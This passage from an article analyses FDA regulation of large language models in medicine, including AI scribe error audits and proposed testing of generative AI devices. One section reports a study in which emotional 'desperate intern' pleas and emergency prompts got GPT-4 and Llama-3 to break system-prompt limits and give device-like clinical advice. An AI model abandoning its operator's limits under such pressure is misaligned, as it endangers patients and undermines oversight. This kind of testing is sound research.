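# Haider Warraich and FDA colleagues on regulating large language models in medicine

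## What is the 2024 paper, and how does the FDA regulate medical AI?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Software can be a medical device, and since 1995 some of that software has used artificial intelligence (AI). Three FDA officials, Haider Warraich, Troy Tazbaz and Robert Califf, gave their view of how this oversight should develop in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Biomedicine*, which the medical journal *JAMA* published online on 15 October 2024 and in print on 21 January 2025. They reviewed the agency's history with AI, described possible uses in drug development, clinical research and patient care, and discussed ten issues they thought regulators would have to address. One was the large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for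 which they wanted special evaluation methods.

Califf had been FDA Commissioner since February 2022. Tazbaz directed the Digital Health Center of Excellence, part of the FDA's device centre. Warraich, a physician, had joined the FDA in September 2023 as senior clinical advisor for chronic disease, according to *FDA Provides Perspective on Goals and Challenges for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the article by the law firm Knobbe Martens. He has since moved to a federal programme that funds an AI agent for heart patients.

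The article has no legal force. Sedgwick (2024), a company that manages product recalls, advised manufacturers to read it as a clue to the FDA's likely approach. That seems right, though by January 2026 the agency had a different Commissioner, Marty Makary. The article's main point was that the FDA could not oversee medical AI alone. Many AI models need repeated checks to stay safe and effective, and the trade news site MedTech Dive quoted the article's warning that this effort "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme."

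### How many AI devices there are

The history in the paper begins with PAPNET, a program that used neural networks to help prevent misdiagnosis of cervical cancer. The FDA approved PAPNET in 1995, making it the agency's first partly AI-enabled device. By the time the paper appeared, the agency had authorized almost 1,000 such devices.

Accounts of the paper disagree about another of its figures, a tenfold rise in submissions. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, in *FDA officials outline need for oversight of AI in healthcare, biomedicine*, reported that submissions for AI-based devices had grown tenfold since 2020. The law firm Knobbe Martens, citing the page, said the increase was in applications for new drugs that used AI in their discovery or development, and dated it to 2020–2021. The law firm's version is more plausible. The FDA authorized 114 AI devices in 2020 and 235 in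 2024, according to Mesko (2026), *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Authorizations are not submissions, but it would be odd for device submissions to grow tenfold while authorizations only doubled.

The FDA's list has since grown to 1,614 devices, as of the update of 4 September 2026 (the date is from IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them and cardiology for 154. MedTech Dive, which tracks the list, counted 331 authorizations in 2025, the most in any year, and cautions that the list is not exhaustive. The trade association AdvaMed (2025) describes two of these products. Aidoc's software looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans and alerts the radiologist to suspected cases. Paige's software helps find spots that may be prostate cancer in digital images of biopsy samples. According to Mesko,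 none of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI or an LLM, which was also true of the devices listed in October 2024.

### What makes software a medical device

US law defines a medical device by its purpose. The legal definition, which FDA reproduces in *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, covers an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body without acting chemically as a drug does. It includes both tongue depressors and pacemakers.

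So a great deal depends on a product's "intended use", the general purpose that the party legally responsible for its label has in mind. The FDA does not have to accept that party's account of its intent, and can infer it from the product's advertising, design or distribution. Makers also state narrower "indications for use", which name the disease and the patients the product is for.

The FDA does not actively oversee every product that meets the definition of a device. It explained how this works for newer kinds of AI in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for an advisory meeting that November. A program that teaches clinicians is probably not a device at all. A program that sends health reminders to people with chronic illnesses may be one, but the risk is low, so the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules, which is called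 enforcement discretion. Software that analyses a particular patient's data and tells a doctor what to diagnose or prescribe is a device that the FDA oversees.

The requirements for those devices increase with risk, and since 1976 the law has divided medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, which carry the least risk, must follow general controls, such as registering with the FDA and reporting problems, but most of these devices need no review before sale. Class II devices must also meet special controls for their type, which can include monitoring after release. Class III is for high-risk devices.

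A device's class largely determines which FDA review applies before a company may sell it. Most class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most class II devices go through a lighter process called the 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The maker does this by comparing the two devices' intended use and technology, usually without a new clinical trial. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can use the De Novo route, and later products can then cite that device as their predicate.

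Of the 1,614 authorized AI devices, 1,553 took the 510(k) route, 40 went through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. This affects how much can be inferred from a device's authorization. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device on the market by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search would miss trials that nobody registered or published, but probably not enough of them to change the overall result. Lunde partly blames the 510(k) route's reliance on predicates.

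### Decision support software that is not a device

Congress took some software out of the definition altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, clinical decision support software, which helps a health professional decide what to do, is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns and signals from other measuring equipment.
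- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
- It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

How much software is exempt from regulation depends on how the FDA interprets these conditions, and in its 2022 guidance the agency interpreted them strictly. Because the statute uses the plural "recommendations", the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options, even where only one made clinical sense. It also continued to regulate software for time-critical decisions. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the law contained no such limits.

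The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued the version now in force, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. Software may now give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, for instance a specific approved drug that fits the patient's symptoms and history. Two law firms that studied the 6 January text interpreted this change differently. Cooley wrote in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that such software can now count as a non-device. Covington wrote in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has kept its old reading of the statute and is only declining to enforce it. The FDA's training slides refer to an "Enforcement Discretion Policy" for these products, which supports Covington's reading. The difference matters to developers because the FDA can withdraw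 enforcement discretion without a change in the law.

The FDA has kept its position on time-critical software but changed its reasoning. It now argues that a clinician in a hurry cannot properly review the basis for a recommendation. This argument reflects a worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. Cooley complains that the agency's only citation for this bias is still a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute.

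The FDA had announced the 2026 revision as being about AI, but Covington found that it did not discuss how AI products could meet the four conditions or how the agency would treat a medical chatbot for clinicians. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so a symptom checker that patients use themselves falls outside it.

### Software that changes after authorization

Premarket review suits products that don't change after they go on sale. But makers update their software, and an AI model can perform differently in a hospital whose patients differ from those in its training data. The FDA's general answer is the total product life cycle approach, under which it oversees a product from design and testing through release, use and updates. Evidence from real-world use informs the maker's decisions throughout. So far the agency has applied this approach to fairly stable products.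 As of November 2024, it had never authorized an "unlocked" AI device, one whose model keeps changing with use.

The maker of a locked model can still update it, and a predetermined change control plan makes this easier. The maker describes in its application the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan together with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. These plans only help with changes that the maker can foresee. The agency finished its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024, two months after the paper. The law firm King & Spalding (2024) noted that most of the plans the agency had reviewed by then concerned machine learning, software that learns its task from data.

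From 2017 to 2022 the FDA tried out a more radical idea, the Software Precertification pilot. It would appraise the company as well as the product. A developer with a proven culture of quality, and a commitment to monitor its software in use, could then expect a more streamlined premarket review. The agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), is candid about why this did not work:

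- Only nine companies took part. With ten or more, the FDA would have needed approval from the White House budget office to collect the same information from each.
- The pilot could formally use only the De Novo route, which left few devices to test.
- Any special controls that the FDA wrote for a participant's device would also have bound competitors who later claimed equivalence to it.
- The agency had no power to demand information beyond what the law already required.

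The FDA concluded that the pilot's approach was not practical under existing law and that a new one would need an act of Congress. Two years later, Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf still cited the pilot as an example of the adaptive regulation they had in mind. They acknowledged that such schemes may require new statutory powers, MedTech Dive reported.

### The ten themes

Most of the paper is about AI in general. In the order in which RAPS gives them, its themes are:

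1. fitting AI rules together across the US government and with those of other countries
2. keeping up with the pace of change
3. flexible rules that take account of the risks of different models
4. AI in the development of drugs and other medical products
5. preparing for the unknowns of LLMs and generative AI
6. managing AI over its whole life cycle, with checks in the places where clinicians use it
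7. the responsibilities of the companies that the FDA regulates
8. supply chains, where AI might help to anticipate shortages but can itself suffer outages
9. the balance between large technology companies, start-ups and universities
10. the tension between using AI to raise financial returns and using it to improve health

### Generative AI and related terms

The fifth theme needs some vocabulary. (Newer FDA documents may look unfamiliar here: under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", with no change of meaning.)

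*Generative AI* produces new text, images or other content modelled on the data it learned from. A medical example is a simulated patient whose answers adapt in real time as a trainee practises. Aidoc's clot detector, by contrast, finds a pattern in an existing scan.

A *large language model* is generative AI trained on large amounts of text. It learns how words relate to one another and uses those relationships to predict and produce language. Doctors may use one in an AI scribe, software that turns their conversations with patients into clinical notes.

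A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on. In the FDA's example, one foundation model could be the basis for both a program that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report on the same sample.

A *hallucination* is false content that a model presents as fact. In an example from the paper, quoted by MedTech Dive, even models that only summarize medical notes "can hallucinate or include diagnoses not discussed ..."

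## Why do large language models strain the rules for medical devices?

Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf wanted special methods for evaluating LLMs because nobody can foresee everything such a model will produce. Their argument, as MedTech Dive and RAPS quote it, goes roughly like this:

1. Use of an LLM can have "unforeseen, emergent consequences". Even a tool that only summarizes visits can add a diagnosis that nobody discussed.
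2. Performance depends on where clinicians use the tool, so someone has to check it "in the environment in which it is being used", and keep checking.
3. The effort this takes "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme".
4. Clinicians should not carry an undue share of that work.
5. So the field needs tools that assess LLMs "in the contexts and settings in which they will be used".

Warraich and his colleagues were discussing all medical AI when they wrote about local checks and the scale of the effort, but both points apply more strongly to LLMs.

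The invented diagnosis shows that a clerical task can produce a clinical error, which the next doctor may act on. It is a slightly odd example of an unforeseen problem, though, because hallucination was a well-known defect by October 2024.

### Outputs that vary

A tester can run Aidoc's clot detector on scans that experts have already read and count the missed clots and false alarms. An LLM, however, accepts almost any text and can answer in countless ways. Gary Weissman, a physician and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that the same text entered ten times will give ten different outputs. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports that outputs can vary even when developers turn the model's randomness setting to zero. The FDA acknowledged in an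 August 2026 discussion paper that a generative AI device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, MedTech Dive reported.

Testers can handle variation in a model's answers by repeating each question and reporting the share of acceptable answers. Deciding what counts as acceptable is harder, because two good summaries of the same patient visit may share few sentences, and someone has to judge each one.

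Another difficulty is change over time, which is already awkward for premarket review. The FDA noted in its November 2024 briefing paper that generative AI products often rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often".

### General-purpose models and intended use

The FDA normally authorizes a device for a specific use, but an LLM will answer questions about almost anything. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether instructions alone could keep a general LLM within the limits for software that doesn't count as a medical device (*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, 2025).

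They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024. Their prompt told the model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and had no FDA authorization. It could support a clinician's judgement, but it must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency. The researchers first asked for advice on preventive care. Then they described an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally they pleaded for help as a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, then repeated the whole experiment with a longer prompt that included 48 examples from the FDA's guidance.

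The table gives the share of final responses that broke the rules and offered device-like advice.

| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The prompts worked for routine questions but failed in emergencies, where the 48 examples made little difference. Each percentage is based on only 25 responses, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

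Weissman and colleagues judged all of the advice clinically appropriate, but that seems to conflict with their own list of sample recommendations. Llama-3's output included aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither condition.

The study shows that a prompt did not keep these two models' output within a legal category, but it doesn't rule out other methods. In four of the preventive care runs, Llama-3 displayed device-like advice and then quickly replaced it with a refusal. A separate filter seems to have done this, and a device maker could build a stricter one. The researchers note that other prompts might have worked better, and that they tested the models on a task outside the software's stated purpose. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

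The FDA has since relaxed its rule on single recommendations but not its rule on time-critical decisions, so the answers in the emergency scenarios would probably count as device-like today.

Weissman and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could find better methods of confining an LLM to its approved use, or the FDA could create a regulatory route for "generalized" decision support that is not tied to one disease or task. They admit that nobody knows how best to establish safety and effectiveness across such a broad range of uses.

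### Uses outside the FDA's reach

GPT-4 and Llama-3 are not medical devices, even when they advise a desperate intern on what to do. Most general LLMs carry a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice, and in September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots were still outside the FDA's purview. Besides exempting some decision support, Congress has excluded several other kinds of software by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists software for administrative support of a health facility, for a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, for electronic patient records, and for storing or displaying certain data.

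AI scribes mostly fall outside FDA oversight too. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a think tank, expects this for tools that merely transcribe clinical notes. According to the law firm Covington, the FDA has signalled that it sees clinical documentation software as administrative support, but its view of the full range of such tools is unclear. The January 2026 guidance discusses software that turns a radiologist's findings into a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA may decline to enforce the device rules for such software, provided that a clinician stays involved and the software does not analyse the image itself.

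Ong and colleagues doubt that a scribe that writes summaries is only an administrative tool. The model has to interpret clinical information to write a summary, and the summary may influence whoever reads it next. They judge that such a scribe is not a device in the United States, is probably one in the United Kingdom and may be one in the European Union.

The 2024 paper's argument has a gap, because its most concrete example of what can go wrong with an LLM is a type of product that the FDA mostly doesn't oversee. Better device testing alone wouldn't cover it. Many companies seem to prefer to stay outside the FDA's oversight. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" until the agency makes clear what it will require.

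### How often AI scribes get things wrong

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who tried an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 drafts from their own visits and found hallucinations in 41 of them, or 11.5%. Omissions were more common, at 18%. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another included a history of osteoporosis without any evidence. Most errors were mild to moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

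A more recent audit found problems in a larger share of notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. They used an AI model to search the 565 resulting notes for errors, then had two AI models try to refute each important candidate error. At least one error survived this check in 177 notes (31.3%), counting omissions and distortions as well as inventions. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. One scribe recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

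The scribes in this audit had no access to a patient record, which might have supplied names and dates in a real clinic. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%. Clinicians checked 33 of the errors that the AI reviewers had accepted and agreed that 32 were real. They also thought that all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw were real errors, so either the AI reviewers were too strict or clinicians tend to agree with whatever is flagged for them.

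The number of errors found depends heavily on how strictly reviewers judge. Fox and colleagues repeated part of the review with the same model and evidence, changing only the instruction. The model confirmed 9.3% of the candidate errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of sampled notes containing a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a preprint from a vendor's research team, argues that earlier studies counted reasonable clinical inference as fabrication. Fox and colleagues report that treating such inference as supported cut the rate of flagged hallucinations on the same notes by a factor of nearly four.

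A model's error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had doctors annotate 12,999 sentences of LLM-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If hallucinations occurred independently in each sentence, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

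Physicians' own notes also contain invented details. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits.

The lack of an agreed measure of errors is probably the important point for the 2024 paper's argument. Two hospitals could use the same scribe, check it carefully and report very different error rates because their reviewers worked to different standards. This inconsistency is a better reason to want new assessment tools than any single hallucination rate.

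### Does the setting matter?

In the audit by Fox and colleagues, 43.4% of notes from British primary care consultations contained an error, compared with 28.3% of notes from American outpatient visits. The two sets of recordings differ in other ways, so the difference in error rates may not be due to country or type of clinic.

Language is a clearer case, because a test in a clinic where everyone speaks English cannot show how an AI scribe handles an interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a 2026 study of simulated visits, found that two scribes carried 55% and 60% of an interpreter's mistakes into the clinical note, though the sample was only 20 mistakes. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, clinicians who used a scribe in Dutch report that it changed the stomach drug pantoprazole to "plantenzorg", which means plant care.

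The final record also depends on the doctor. At UC Davis, individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the AI-written words on average. The same scribe could therefore be fairly safe in one clinic and less safe in another.

### How many notes would someone have to check?

The following calculation is an illustration, and its workloads are assumptions.

Suppose a hospital checks 300 notes from an AI scribe and finds no invented diagnosis. If the notes are a random sample and a fraction *p* of all the scribe's notes contain an invented diagnosis, the chance of seeing 300 clean notes is (1 − *p*)^300, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. So the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* clean notes put the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n*.

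A rate of 1% would still be one invented diagnosis in every hundred visits. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the hospital needs about 3,000 clean notes. Now suppose that ten hospitals use the scribe, that the vendor updates it four times a year, and that each hospital repeats the check after every update:

10 hospitals × 4 updates × 3,000 notes = 120,000 notes a year

At five minutes per note, that is 10,000 hours for one type of error in one product, or about five people working full time for a year.

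The total assumes that every hospital needs its own check. If the scribe behaved identically at all ten, they could share one sample of 3,000 notes per update, and the work would shrink to 1,000 hours. The more the scribe's performance varies between hospitals, the less they can pool their results, so the paper's claims about local performance and scale depend on each other.

It also takes far fewer checks to identify a bad tool than to confirm that a good one is reliable. At the UC Davis rate of 11.5%, a sample of about 25 notes would very probably contain a hallucination. The thousands of checks are necessary only for a scribe that has already done well on small samples.

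Even small samples are hard to get. The UC Davis team asked each physician to rate 20 notes, for a total of 620 ratings, but received only 356 despite repeated reminders. Reviewers also need something to compare the notes with, and the congressional watchdog GAO warned in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) that some scribes may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits independent checks. Califf remained concerned about validation after he left the FDA. Stanford Medicine (2025) reported his warning that no US health system could then validate an AI algorithm.

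According to Knobbe Martens, the 2024 paper proposed developing monitoring first in fields with strong evidence for clinical decisions, such as cardiology and oncology, or in lower-risk work where clinicians have time to evaluate the output.

### Gottlieb's objection: too much review

Scott Gottlieb, FDA Commissioner from 2017 to 2019, thinks the agency's regulation could keep useful software off the market. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, Gottlieb (2025) criticized the agency's 2022 guidance on decision support software, which has since been replaced. He argued that under that guidance, software could count as a medical device merely because it combined scans, laboratory results and consultation reports in a way that a doctor could not easily follow. One such feature might make a whole electronic record system a device, so vendors would leave the feature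 out.

Gottlieb would exempt tools from premarket review if they add to a clinician's information without making the diagnosis or treatment decision themselves. The tools would still have to meet FDA criteria for design and validation, and the agency would then use evidence from practice to verify that they improve decisions.

Some companies now avoid FDA review, which suggests he is right about the incentives. The best reply is that whether a tool "only informs" depends on what the clinician does with it. An invented diabetes diagnosis is just information until somebody prescribes treatment based on it. The doctor who saw the patient may catch the mistake, but a colleague who reads the record a year later has no way to. At UC Davis, physicians made no edits to 14.9% of the AI notes for which the vendor had data. Some of those notes presumably needed none, so the figure is only weak evidence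 of careless checking.

Gottlieb also cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than the participating physicians, but access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. He partly blames the separate portal they had to use. He may be right, but the result also shows that a tool that provides good information does not necessarily improve decisions.

His plan relies on evidence gathered after release, which Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf thought developers and clinicians were not yet equipped to collect. The FDA has still moved some way towards his position. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, considers accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA's device centre has offered this trade before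 but has been reluctant to carry it out.

### Ong's objection: the wrong kind of oversight

Ong and colleagues have the opposite worry. They argue that the total product life cycle approach, which Warraich and his co-authors wanted to build on, leaves too many of the risks of LLMs uncovered. They find difficulties at each phase:

- **Design.** The approach suits a narrowly defined problem, and LLMs have broad uses.
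- **Training data.** Developers gather text from the internet and many other sources, and nobody can examine it all thoroughly.
- **Validation.** There are no standard measures of performance, and nobody knows how a new version of the underlying model will affect the products built on it.
- **Monitoring.** Long answers need human reviewers, which makes continuous checks hard to automate. Clinicians may also carry an invented detail from one note to the next until its origin is untraceable.

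They propose adaptive rules, which regulators would relax while trials show no harm and tighten if harm emerges. They also favour regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out products in a restricted setting with fewer requirements.

Most of these difficulties make life cycle oversight harder but don't provide a real alternative. Adaptive rules also depend on data about how a product performs after release. The FDA argued in 2024 that rapid change made its commitment to the life cycle approach more relevant, and it was willing to explore options that might need new legal powers. Regulators can partly make up for not seeing the training data by testing outputs more thoroughly.

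The underlying model is a harder problem. A company that builds a scribe on another firm's foundation model may not control when that model changes, or know what changed, so a predetermined change control plan may not help it much. In the illustration above, each unexpected update would require checking another 3,000 notes at every hospital.

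## How could a generative AI device be tested before and after release?

Five weeks after the 2024 paper called for better tools, the FDA consulted outside experts about generative AI devices. Its new Digital Health Advisory Committee met for the first time on 20 and 21 November 2024. Califf opened the meeting by stressing how hard the technology is to regulate, according to Medtech Insight's *Generative AI Devices The Focus Of First FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee*. The FDA set out its own ideas in the discussion paper of August 2026, which is much more specific than the committee's advice but still consists largely of proposals and questions.

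### The November 2024 meeting

The FDA asked the committee what evidence makers should supply before release, what new controls the risks require, and how to monitor a device in use. It pointed out that these questions are harder to answer because foundation models change over time and a device maker may know little about the data used to build them.

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee wanted makers to report, before release, the device's hallucination and error rates, the severity of the errors, and whether repeated tests give consistent results. Makers should also describe the foundation model, including its known failures, any limits on its inputs and outputs, and whether it is locked. The evidence could include benchmarking, here meaning a comparison with other models. It should also include a plan for monitoring the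 device after release, especially if the maker knows little about the foundation model.

The committee considered it essential to keep a trained human in the loop for clinical use, but doubted that training alone would make a device safe. It warned that human-like answers could lead people to rely on a device too much. It also discussed a trial deployment before wide release, and wanted automated checks for hallucinations and for data drift, a gradual change in the data that a device receives.

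Most of this is sensible, but the committee didn't suggest a passing score for any of the measures it named. Two of its monitoring ideas would also be difficult in practice. It recommended comparing each hospital's data with the training data, but a device maker can't do this if the foundation model's developer keeps the training data secret. The maker would probably have to use its own premarket test data as the baseline. The committee also discussed tracking how often clinicians correct a device. At UC Davis, doctors differed so much in how heavily they edited AI notes that a change in the correction rate might only reflect a change of staff.

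Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted oversight "more stringent and demanding than current requirements". It also asked for disclosure of how often each device is likely to hallucinate. This request is reasonable, but the scribe audits suggest the figures would mean little until makers count hallucinations the same way.

The industry group AdvaMed argued after the meeting that the FDA could already regulate these products adequately before and after release, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review routes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

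### Two axes of risk

In the 2026 paper, the FDA proposes placing each generative AI function on a grid. The fullest public account of the proposal is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, so it has an interest in the outcome.

One axis is how independently the function acts. It ranges from providing information that doesn't direct action, to providing information that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe.

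In the FDA's examples for the grid, advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department is high risk, although it too is only information. Gottlieb, by contrast, proposed an exemption for tools that only inform a clinician. An AI that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself.

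Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive, so makers could not easily use such wording to get a lower position on the grid. A tool for patients might rank higher than the same tool for doctors, because patients are less able to check the output. The FDA would also look at how a whole conversation is likely to develop, since a chat can begin with general information and end with a specific instruction.

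Lenz compares the grid to the international standard for device risk management, which considers the probability and severity of harm. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the probability of harm depends on both how often the device is wrong and how often nobody catches the mistake, and the independence axis mainly concerns the second. Suppose a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and doctors catch nine out of ten errors (both figures are invented). Errors then reach 0.2% of patients, so a fully autonomous agent would need an error rate of 0.2% to do as well. A device's position on the grid therefore helps determine the accuracy it needs, and testing is the only way to find out whether it meets that requirement.

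### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach for generative AI devices, which have too many possible inputs to test them all. The approach is similar to how doctors are assessed. They can't be tested on every case they might meet, so they pass exams, practise under supervision and are periodically reassessed.

It would start with benchmarking, which means running the device through a large number of test cases without involving patients. The maker would test the finished product, not the foundation model alone. The FDA lists ten elements, from which the maker would test those relevant to the product's use and risk:

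- **Safety:** recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended task, and admitting uncertainty
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as adjusting a dose for kidney function, and communication
- **Generalizability:** consistent answers when testers repeat or reword a question, and performance in different groups of patients
- **Agentic skills:** planning safely, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step

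The test of whether a device stays within its task would include emotional manipulation, so it might have caught the models that strayed from theirs in response to Weissman's "desperate intern" prompt. A device that refuses too many requests would also fail.

The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks have weaknesses. The questions may have been in the model's training data, the best models may all score near the maximum, and the cases may not resemble real patients. The FDA would expect makers to set their methods and passing criteria in advance and to use graders who are independent of both the maker and the model's developer.

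Those graders could be LLMs. Innolitics suggests that clinicians might grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports, and an LLM trained on their judgements might grade the rest. At five minutes per report, that would save 750 hours of clinicians' time. But the audit by Fox and colleagues showed that an LLM's verdicts can depend heavily on how strict its instructions are. Even an LLM fully independent of the maker can grade badly, so clinicians would have to keep checking samples of its work.

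Benchmarks can't show how a device will fit into real care, so the second stage is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five methods, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. retrospective evaluation, which uses data from past patients
2. shadow deployment, in which the device runs during real care but its outputs are hidden from the people providing it
3. standardized interactions with actors trained to play patients
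4. adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases
5. a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomized trial

Not every device would need a prospective study.

### How two products might fare

The FDA has not specified what testing it would require at each position on the grid, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. The two examples below are therefore guesses about how the proposal might work.

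The first product is an LLM that lists possible diagnoses for a doctor. It ranks low for independence because the doctor decides what to do, though it would move up if it urged the doctor to act on one diagnosis. The consequences of an error depend on the disease. Leaving out a mild rash matters little and leaving out a heart attack matters a lot, so a tool for all of general medicine would probably rank high on that axis. (It might also escape review altogether, if it met the four conditions for exempt decision support.)

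The maker could take old cases in which the final diagnosis is known, hide the diagnosis, and count how often the tool's list includes it. Repeating and rewording the cases would test consistency. Shadow deployment at several hospitals could then show whether the tool works with local records. None of these tests would show whether the list improves doctors' decisions, and the study that Gottlieb cites suggests it may not. Comparing doctors working with and without the tool would test this, and could use written cases instead of patients.

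The second product is an agent that changes the dose of a heart drug. It belongs in the third or fourth category for independence, depending on whether a clinician supervises it. The consequences of an error could be severe, since too high a dose of a beta blocker, for example, can slow the heart dangerously. Benchmarks could test how the agent handles kidney function, drug interactions and implausible data such as a mistyped blood pressure, and whether it stops and asks a human when it should.

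The next step would be shadow deployment, in which the agent would propose doses that the treating doctor couldn't see, and reviewers would look for dangerous proposals. But this can't show how patients would have fared on the agent's doses, because they took the doctor's. Once the two disagree, every later blood pressure reading reflects the doctor's choice, so the agent's sequence of decisions remains untested. The agent would therefore probably need a prospective study, ideally randomized, and it would be prudent to start with a clinician approving every change.

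### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

The FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring.

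Innolitics proposed such a trade at the 2024 meeting. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product on one population, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Monitoring also costs less up front, which matters to a small company with no revenue yet.

This seems right, but patients then encounter the unpredicted failures. Suppose the heart drug agent makes a serious dosing error in one in 1,000 patients. A study of 300 patients would have about a 74% chance of containing no such error. Monitoring the first 10,000 patients would very likely reveal the problem, but by then about ten of them would have received a seriously wrong dose.

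Monitoring also works only if someone can recognize the error. When a patient with heart disease dies, it may not be obvious that software contributed, and a monitoring programme without a comparison group could miss a modest increase in deaths. The trade makes more sense for products whose mistakes can be seen quickly and corrected easily.

Existing rules may not fit the trade well either. Lenz notes that under the FDA's quality system rules, a design change is the trigger for verification after release, but a generative AI device can get worse without one.

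### Foundation models that the maker doesn't control

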